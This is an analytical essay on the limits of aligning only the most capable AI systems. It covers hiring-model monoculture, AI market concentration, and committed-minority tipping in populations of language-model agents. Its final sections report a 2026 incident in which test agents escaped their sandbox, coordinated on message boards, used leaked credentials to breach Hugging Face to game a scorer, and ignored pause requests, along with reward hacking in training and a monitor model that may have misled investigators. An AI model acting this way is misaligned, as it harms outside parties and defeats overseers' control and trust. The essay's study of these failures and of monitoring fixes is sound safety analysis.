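The effect on applicants can be much larger. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If they err independently, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all use the same screening system, it is 20%. Qualified applicants are accepted by an average of four of the five employers in both cases, so an auditor who checked one employer at a time would find no difference.

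Employers who use different models fall somewhere in between. Kohli did not test hiring, but his average error correlation of 0.39 is a rough guide to how much different models' mistakes overlap.

| How the five employers screen | Qualified applicants rejected by all five, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 32 |
| With different models, error correlation 0.39 | about 3,700 to 7,800 |
| With one shared model | 20,000 |

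The middle row is a range because the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all five fail together. The lower figure comes from assuming that applicants vary gradually in how likely the models are to misjudge them. The higher figure comes from assuming that the five models share one verdict 39% of the time and decide independently otherwise. Under either assumption, buying from five suppliers leaves more than a hundred times as many people with no offer as independent screening would.

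Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested for this pattern in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They counted the people whom every system got wrong and compared that count with the number expected if the systems' errors were independent. Systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how they adapted it.

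*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (2023), a follow-up by Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Again, some people got the wrong result from every available system. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another system had already classified correctly. This counts against the view that improving the best system is enough, since the people whom every system had misclassified gained least. However, neither study followed real job applicants.

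More recent work suggests that large language models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, reports that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The paper also tested models on screening CVs and found effects on hiring in line with the theory of monoculture.

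Five human recruiters would not err independently either, so the figure of 32 in the table is an ideal that ordinary hiring probably never reached. Recruiters may share prejudices about accents, universities or career gaps, and a common system without those prejudices could leave fewer people with no offers. But recruiters' moods and personal tastes differ from firm to firm, and a shared system removes that variation.

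### Whether a few developers will supply everyone

Landlords and employers can only use different models if enough developers make them. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) found strong competition but also several forces that could end it. When the first draft circulated in September 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead, and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a public ranking based on users' votes. The top model, also from OpenAI, had an expected win rate of only 55.3% against the runner-up. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

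Prices fell as the models became more alike. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4 output by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit.

At that kind of price, firms with large fixed costs struggle to recover them. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with a million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, but one with a hundred million needs only $10 from each. The largest seller can therefore charge less than its rivals and still make a profit. These economies of scale become stronger as training becomes more expensive. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, cites estimates that Google spent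 $650 million on training Gemini and that the cost of leading models was doubling every six months. At that rate, a leading model two years later would cost about $10 billion.

Korinek and Vipra have two main worries about competition. One is that the market could tip, with the leader's advantages reinforcing one another until rivals could no longer catch up. In November 2024, OpenAI still had many more users and much more revenue than its rivals because it had been first, although their models were almost as good. The other worry is vertical integration, where a developer merges or allies with the firms that supply its chips and data or sell products built on its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta already have large private stores of data, which new developers find harder to match now that many websites block AI crawlers. By one estimate, 79% of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawler.

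Some of this integration has already happened through investment. Microsoft, Google and Amazon own stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, which buy computing power from them. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that such deals bind developers to companies they might otherwise displace. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, so Amazon now profits when a possible competitor does well.

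### Two developers or many

By spring 2026, some observers thought the field had narrowed to two companies. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five that had been able to spend the billions needed for a leading model, but judged that three of them were not getting results for their money, which left OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, the economics writer Noah Smith also described two dominant companies, and thought that Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI in revenue or soon would. If so, being first did not protect OpenAI for long, which is evidence against tipping, at least between the two leaders.

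Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*, from July 2026, describes a much more competitive market. It lists six leading developers with very similar models and reports discounts of up to 75%. These accounts measure different things, since a company can have a good model and few paying customers.

The number of developers may also matter less than it seems. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, two developers with equal shares count as 1.4 independent ones, and five with equal shares count as 2.0. More developers would still help keep prices down, because customers can leave one that charges too much. They would do much less to help a job applicant whom all the models misjudge.

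Smith's April 2026 essay gives a reason the two leaders might pull further ahead. Anthropic had just delayed the wide release of its model Mythos because the model was so good at hacking. Smith argued that if attackers have a very strong model, defenders need one at least as good, and neither side can settle for a weaker one. Banks and other firms would have to pay whatever the top developers charged. He expected the same in other contests, such as litigation, fraud prevention and financial trading.

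This is one of the better arguments for premise 3, that the most capable systems will have most of the influence, because these customers choose a system for its capability. But it covers only part of the market. A firm that wants its invoices sorted isn't competing against anyone at that task, so a cheap model will do. Even in security, a published fix protects every customer who installs it, so not every firm needs to buy the best model. Smith acknowledged that some people doubted Mythos was so good at hacking. He also thought that if progress slowed, Google and Chinese developers might catch up and drive prices down.

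A financial crash could also concentrate the market. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (November 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first. The railway boom led to financial panics in 1873, 1893 and 1896. According to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on AI data centres will come to 3.63% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24% for the railways at their height.

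AI companies also took on $570 billion of new debt in 2026 by July, according to Persuasion. A company that earns money from advertising or cloud computing could survive a crash that ruined a developer dependent on loans, and could then buy that developer's models, staff and chips cheaply. The survivors would owe their position to their finances, and the best model might belong to one of the companies that failed.

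Because so many conflicting forces shape the market, Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, does not predict a single outcome in *Who Wins AI?* (2026). He describes four possible markets, based on how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

| Future | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Firms that build and distribute applications |
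| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A great deal | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Little | Firms with their own data in a particular field |
| Big AI | No | A great deal | A handful of very large companies |

Gahntz points out that only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of the leading developers. That scenario also best fits the argument for aligning the strongest systems first, because a few models would be better than the rest and too expensive to copy. In Brent Crude AI, a few companies would produce models of about equal quality, so all of them would need attention. Specialized Frontiers would have no strongest system overall, so a safety team would have to work field by field. In Generic AI, buyers could switch easily, but many of the models might still have the same faults.

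All four futures carry a risk of excessive concentration, and the companies that supply chips and computing power do well in each. Their influence doesn't depend on a model's capability or work through the model's decisions. For example, a cloud provider that cut off a developer would stop the developer's model whether or not it was aligned.

### What aligning the strongest model would change

Shared use has one advantage for safety. If a thousand employers screen applicants with the same model and it treats people with foreign names unfairly, its developer can correct the fault for all of them at once. So aligning the strongest model could do a great deal of good if most firms also build on it. But firms adapt models in their own ways, and the mixed results that Bommasani and his colleagues found suggest that correcting the underlying model may not fix every product.

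With RealPage, as in Project Deal, aligning the system more closely with its users would not have helped the other side. The landlords wanted higher rents, and a more capable and faithful system might have cost renters more. An AI trained to obey the law might have refused to use rivals' confidential leases, but someone would first have had to decide that this was illegal, and the federal case ended without such a finding. The settlement instead dealt directly with the data and with the features that held rents up.

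Applicants whom every employer rejects need a different remedy, because the fault may not be misalignment. A screening model can be aligned with employers' intentions and still misjudge people. Greater accuracy helps, but a shared model would have to cut its error rate from 20% to 0.03% to shut out as few people as five independent screeners who each wrongly reject 20%.

Restoring some independence is much cheaper. Suppose each of the five employers has a person review a random tenth of the rejected applications, and that person always recognises a qualified applicant. The chance that none of the five reviews a given person's application is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the share of qualified people rejected everywhere falls from 20% to about 12%. If each employer reviews three tenths, it falls to 3.4%. Real reviewers would miss some qualified people, and would miss more if they knew the model's decision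 and deferred to it.

Another proposal, *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), would spread the work over thousands of models. A "router" would send each request to the model that suits it best, using ratings from "judge" models that assess the others for accuracy, legality or bias. Several of the researchers work for Martian, a company that develops such routers. The system would give small specialist developers a way into a market where most people use one general model for everything.

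However, the router would itself be a shared system. If most employers used the same one, it might send all their CVs to the same specialist model, and applicants would again face one model across those employers. The judges would also decide which developers got any work, so a judge of modest ability could influence the market more than the most capable model it rated.

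## Small committed groups that change the behaviour of many agents

RealPage could move rents because so many landlords used it. But a small group of agents can sometimes change what everyone does, even without many users or a better model. Its members never change their behaviour, while the other agents adapt to those around them. Researchers call this group a committed minority. The critical share is the smallest fraction of the population it must make up to succeed.

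Committed minorities have the most power over conventions, behaviours that people follow mainly because others do. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) gives the example of a crowded pavement, where it hardly matters which side people walk on as long as they all choose the same one.

### How a convention forms and falls

Researchers study conventions with the naming game. Agents meet in random pairs, and each picks a name for the same object without seeing the other's choice. Both gain if the names match and lose if they differ. Each agent remembers its last few meetings and uses them to guess what its next partner will say. No agent is rewarded for agreement across the whole group, but the group usually settles on one name. Once a name is slightly more common than the rest, it becomes the best guess, so more agents choose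 it and it becomes more common still.

After that, the convention persists because an agent that tries another name usually loses. Members of a committed minority keep using a different name even when they lose. If there are enough of them, the other agents hear the new name so often that it starts to look like the better guess.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a committed minority must be to change a convention among people. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Pairs of players each named a pictured face, winning money if their names matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. Planted players (confederates), who made up between 15% and 35% of each group, then began using the same alternative name in every round.

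In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where confederates made up at least 25%, between 72% and 100% of the other players were using it. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The confederates had no more authority or wealth than the other players. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal, and ten groups are too few to estimate it precisely.

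A model that Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, analysed shows why a quarter can be enough. An ordinary agent uses whichever of two names it has heard more often in its last few meetings. Let *C* be the committed share, *r* the fraction of all the names spoken that are the new one, and Φ(*r*) the chance that an ordinary agent says the new name. Once the population has settled down,

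*r* = *C* + (1 − *C*)Φ(*r*),

because committed agents always say the new name and the others say it with probability Φ(*r*).

If agents remember three meetings, they say the new name when they heard it in at least two of them, so Φ(*r*) = 3*r*² − 2*r*³. With 5% committed, an ordinary agent at first has less than a 1% chance of having heard the new name at least twice, so few agents switch and the new name settles at about 6% of everything said. With 12% committed, the new name keeps spreading, because each convert makes it more common and so produces more converts, until every agent uses it. The critical share for a memory of three is exactly one ninth, and the same equation gives the critical share for other memory lengths.

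| Meetings each agent remembers | Critical share |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Any committed agents are enough, given time |
| 3 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 16.5% |
| 12 | 24.2% |

The last figure is very close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues calculated for large groups whose members remember 12 meetings, about as many as their players seemed to remember. A longer memory makes a convention harder to overturn because agents need more evidence before they switch. But in their simulations, the critical share stayed well below half even when agents remembered more than 100 meetings.

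### Populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the naming game with language models. Each population consisted of copies of one model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Each agent received a description of a two-player game and a list of its recent meetings, then chose a letter. Agents gained 100 points for matching the other player's letter and lost 50 for a mismatch. The agents were not told that they belonged to a population.

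Most of the experiments used 24 agents with a memory of five meetings. When the agents had ten letters to choose from, every model's population settled on the same letter. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longest, and the other three needed about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed.

Populations of agents can favour one letter over another even though all the letters are equally good. When the choice was between Q and M, single agents with no memory showed no significant preference, but populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, and populations of Llama 2 did so in 36 of 40. Populations of Claude settled on M in 26 of 40. If both letters were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twelve.

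The bias appears once agents have a history. After a Llama 3.1 agent has failed twice, first by saying M when its partner said Q and then by saying Q when its partner said M, it says M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it says Q next only 45% of the time. Over many meetings, such asymmetries push the whole population towards M. A developer who tested only new agents, one at a time, would miss this. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can also override a preference that individual agents do have.

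Flint Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always gave the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention. M is the stronger convention, the one populations tend to reach by themselves.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
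| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends heavily on which convention it is. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent could move the group from Q to M, but moving it from M to Q took six. Llama 3.1 agents switched from Q to M with no committed agents, so their agreement on Q was never stable. Overturning M among Llama 2 agents took a committed majority of two thirds of the population.

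Comparisons between the models are less reliable. The Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and in Wyse and Foxall's model that difference alone lowers the critical share from 16.5% to 11.1%. The researchers ran each test three times for Llama 3 and ten times for the other models. The percentages are also coarse, because each agent in a population of 24 is more than 4% of the total.

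### Larger populations and indirect tipping

A group of 24 agents is small compared with the populations companies may run. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 100 to 10,000 agents in *Indirect tipping*. Asking a language model to make every choice would have taken too much computation, so they recorded the model's probability of choosing each name for each possible memory, and the simulated agents drew their choices from these probabilities. There were only 85 possible memories, because the agents chose between two names and remembered three meetings. The researchers did this for four open-weight models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek.

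In small populations, chance can make the critical share vary considerably from run to run. As the population grows, the share may rise or fall, depending on the model and the names, before settling at a fixed value. Beyond that point, the committed group has to grow in proportion to the population. If the critical share is 10%, a population of 100 takes ten committed agents and a population of 10,000 takes 1,000, though all 1,000 could be copies of one cheap model that one person controls.

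In large populations, the size of the committed group needed still depended on the names. Among agents based on DeepSeek's model, a committed group of 3% was enough to replace "sadness" with "joy", but replacing "joy" with "sadness" took more than 63%.

Tipping is indirect when the population passes through an intermediate convention before it reaches the final one. Flint and colleagues found that this can require a smaller committed group than a direct challenge, or achieve a change that no direct challenge could. Few indirect routes have these advantages. Among those with one intermediate convention, fewer than 10% reduced the total commitment needed. But because some routes do work this way, a convention may resist a rival in direct competition and still eventually give way to it. Testing a single direct challenge can therefore make a population look safer than it is, and with only eight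 possible conventions there are 56 direct changes to check. Flint and colleagues note that people could also use an indirect route to move agents from a harmful convention to a safer one.

In these simulations, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, instead placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks, where each agent met only its neighbours. They measured critical shares in populations of 10,000. On the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents had the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. The agents were otherwise identical, so position alone changed the number needed more than tenfold. For most of the models, populations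 on networks were also easier to tip than those in which any agent could meet any other, so the earlier experiments may overstate how robust a population is.

### From names to markets and institutions

In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) call simulations of society with language-model agents an "emerging but still unreliable methodology" and cite assessments that found the agents inconsistent and biased. They prefer models with simple, visible rules. In their own such model, committed agents moved around a network and, in most configurations, eventually converted everyone. A committed minority can therefore win without language models, but the share it needs depends heavily on the assumptions. The range from 2% to 67% among language models is another reason not to apply any single figure to a real system.

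The criticism is strongest when researchers use language models as substitutes for people. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they were instead studying how populations of AI agents behave. In that case, the agents' inconsistency and bias are part of what the experiment should measure. A more serious problem is that deployed agents do much more than choose letters. The evidence also comes largely from one group of researchers. Andrea Baronchelli is an author of the human experiment, the 2025 study and both 2026 simulations.

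Some evidence suggests that conformity matters for more than names. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined opinions in groups of 20 to 500 agents, using three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In larger groups, the majority's influence generally stayed the same or grew slightly stronger, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. The paper concludes that larger groups are likely to be at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as groups of 50.

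Markets have conventions too. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that automated pricing agents can settle on any of several price levels, including some above the competitive one. But in a naming game, both conventions are equally good and no agent can go bankrupt. Suppose 20% of agents are committed and no one else has switched yet. Under Flint Ashery and colleagues' payoffs, a committed agent loses 20 points per meeting on average, while an ordinary agent gains 70. A trader that kept losing money would soon run out, or its owner would stop it. A committed minority in a market therefore needs someone willing to cover its losses, so wealth matters again. The commitment is also weaker if the owner might give up, and Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus* that the strength of commitment changes the critical share.

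Institutions differ from pure conventions in other ways. When people vote for what they want regardless of how others vote, a committed quarter has only a quarter of the votes. It can decide the outcome only if the other voters want to vote the way others do. Many rules are also enforced with penalties, whereas a pure convention depends only on people's wish to coordinate. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* adds that the first people to change often put themselves at a disadvantage, even when people share reasons to change.

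Footbinding in China shows how strong such a norm can be. Families who did not bind their daughters' feet harmed the girls' chances of marriage. The Manchu government began trying to end the practice in 1665, but according to Ye and Zino most women in northern rural counties still underwent it at the start of the twentieth century. It then disappeared within about 30 years. A naming game reproduces the long stability and the sudden change, but it leaves out the marriage penalty that made the norm hard to overturn.

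Naming games are thus a better guide to message formats, shared labels and other matters where agents mainly need to agree. Agents also reach such agreements outside experiments. Flint and colleagues cite the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which developed their own conventions within hours.

### Influence without capability

These results weaken premise 3, that the few most capable systems hold most of the influence over aggregate outcomes. A minority did decide what everyone else did, but its members only had to repeat one letter, which a one-line program could have done. Influence also wasn't proportional to group size. In a weighted sum, a group with a 21% share can move the outcome only 21% of the distance between the two options, but among the Claude agents, a group of that size moved it the whole distance.

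The experiments did not test whether a few stronger agents could recognise a committed group and resist it, as premise 4 would require, so they do not show that capability is useless. Agents could only choose a name, which left a more capable one no way to persuade its partners, investigate them or warn the others. Every population also consisted of copies of a single model.

Aligning each agent with its instructions would not have prevented the change. The agents were supposed to earn as many points as they could, and once the new name became common, switching to it was the best way to do that. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must also test the alignment of groups of agents.

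Because the critical share varies so much between models, the developer of a widely used model could still help by training it so that its copies are slower to abandon a convention, although they would then also be slower to abandon a bad one. Another approach is to limit how many agents one person can bring into a population, or how many others each agent can reach. The company that runs the platform would have to set those limits, which would apply to the simplest agents as much as to the most capable.

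## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: hundreds of agents from one developer

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and nobody had told the agents to leave the test environment. Like the agents in the naming game, these agents developed shared conventions, but they had real tools instead of only being able to choose a name.

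Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report before publication.

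### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

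From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they all installed software from the same internal service. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used that service to leave a note asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

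The agents also found a way onto the internet. On 10 July, one of them discovered login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and shared them with the rest. On 11 July, agents used these credentials and some previously unknown security flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, running commands on 41 servers and downloading four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

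The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour classified this as the main motive for about 60% of them, and the search for solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, and the attack was unnecessary in either case because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its flag. The agents could have got full marks with the flags they already had.

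### Discovery and response

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began its own investigation on 19 July, after an alert about agents breaking into its internal systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

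OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

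After the intrusion, OpenAI shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights. It isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a new rule that an automated monitor must read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

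The monitoring rule starts at a certain level of capability, so it prioritizes the most capable models. It seems to have had limits in practice. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened. No court has yet tested these allegations.

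### One system or seven hundred

The attack involved about 700 agents running on two models from one developer, OpenAI. About 95% ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The effective number of systems was about 1.1 if each model's influence was proportional to its number of agents, or about 700 if every agent had equal influence and erred independently.

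The agents' behaviour suggests a number much closer to one. They repeatedly had the same ideas without any contact. The agent that founded the main message board did not know that other agents had started a different one five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. Agents also understood messages with almost no context, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

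But the copies did not act as one. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A few refused to join the attack. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation, even though the same agent had found the stolen credentials.

Influence within the group was also unequal. One coordinator, when active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. It had taken over from the board's founder because it had a much larger computing budget left. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so differences in capability can explain little about who led.

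The number that matters depends on the remedy. A safety team would have to retrain two models to remove the tendency to cheat, while engineers would have to separate tens of thousands of agents to stop them from meeting. One developer could have switched off all the agents during the attack if the people who understood what was happening had told those with the authority to do it.

### How one flaw reaches every copy

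OpenAI trained these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If one agent gets a high score by cheating, the adjustment makes cheating more likely in every later copy, because those copies use the adjusted weights.

OpenAI found examples of this in the internal model's training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach it, copied it and received a high score. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common over one training run. OpenAI believes the communication grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

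The test also gave agents no reason to be honest. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent got the same failing score whether it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October article in *Fortune*, reports this analysis and describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts. The model became more willing to break rules in new situations, and in a simulated cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its task.

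This supports OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose during training. METR had listed that among the questions an independent investigation should answer, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

With enough copies, even a rare tendency becomes a serious problem. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board. A developer that tests a hundred copies will probably not see it happen, but among 20,000 copies the chance that at least one does it is 86%. The others then only have to find the board. One agent's discovery can spread to the rest in the same way. After an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The attack followed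 the best-shot rule because one agent's success served them all, while containing the agents followed the weakest-link rule.

The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it, although many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of trying to alert a human, the chance that none would was about 1 in 170,000. Some agents saw no easy way to contact anyone, which may partly explain why none tried, but the 1,200 similar agents still provided no more oversight than one would have.

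Christiano's worry about premise 4 applies here, because the guards may share the agents' fault. Wijk and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their investigation. They could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

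Problems can also pass between models with different weights. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Correcting the earlier agents' model would not have removed those keys and code.

### Other incidents in 2026

Other developers had this problem too. Anthropic's models breached three organisations, and agents from Meta and Google were also involved in cases. Financiarul, again citing *Fortune*, puts the total for leading laboratories at more than 100. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

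Public counts are probably too low. California's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. These were not necessarily all successful attacks, since an agent that reaches the internet without permission may do no damage.

Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. They cite an incident report by the UK government's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

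### Whether capability was the cause

The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion were at or near the frontier. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first account described GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" pre-release model. In later reports, OpenAI described the pre-release model as comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol in scale. The agents found and combined previously unknown security flaws, which a much weaker model probably could not have done.

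Aligning these models would also have made a real difference. In Project Deal and the RealPage case, the systems did what their users wanted at other people's expense. In this case, the agents knew they were breaking the rules. If nearly all of them had refused, as a few did, there would have been no large attack. But someone would have had to examine the internal model, which OpenAI never intended to release, so rules about public releases would not have covered it. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe's rules may not cover it either.

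However, laboratories run this kind of test mostly on their newest models, with many copies running and some safeguards switched off. If 95% of such tests use frontier models, and every model is equally likely to misbehave whatever its capability, frontier models will cause about 95% of the incidents. A fair comparison would give an older model the same tasks, budget and number of copies.

The same highly capable model can be fairly safe in one setting and dangerous in another. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. When it tested its models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Several of the year's other failures began in test environments that people had set up wrongly.

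The kind of training may have mattered more than general capability. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work in teams. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about a tenth of the agents on the board but only about 5% of the attackers. By these figures, roughly 60% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This comparison is rough because the agents had different budgets and some had left before the attack began. But if it is right, ranking the models by general test scores would not have shown why the internal model's agents were more likely to attack.

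The harm also came from agents working as a group. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. This resembles patchwork AGI, in which general capability arises from many narrower agents working together, though most of these agents were copies of one model. Group pressure could also overcome an agent's objections. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A safety test of that agent alone might have recorded only the hesitation.

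OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. People could then run thousands of copies without monitoring, and the developer could not switch them off.

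## A proposal to make networks of agents safe, not only single models

The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably achieved more together than any of them could have alone. Seven months earlier, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), five researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed preparing for this on a much larger scale. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a network of narrower agents instead of one very capable model. They call this patchwork AGI. If they are right, safety researchers who examine only the best single model could miss a network that is more capable than any model in it.

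### Why narrow agents might add up to general capability

In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results. Together they can do a job that none of them can do alone. An agent with A's role is called an orchestrator.

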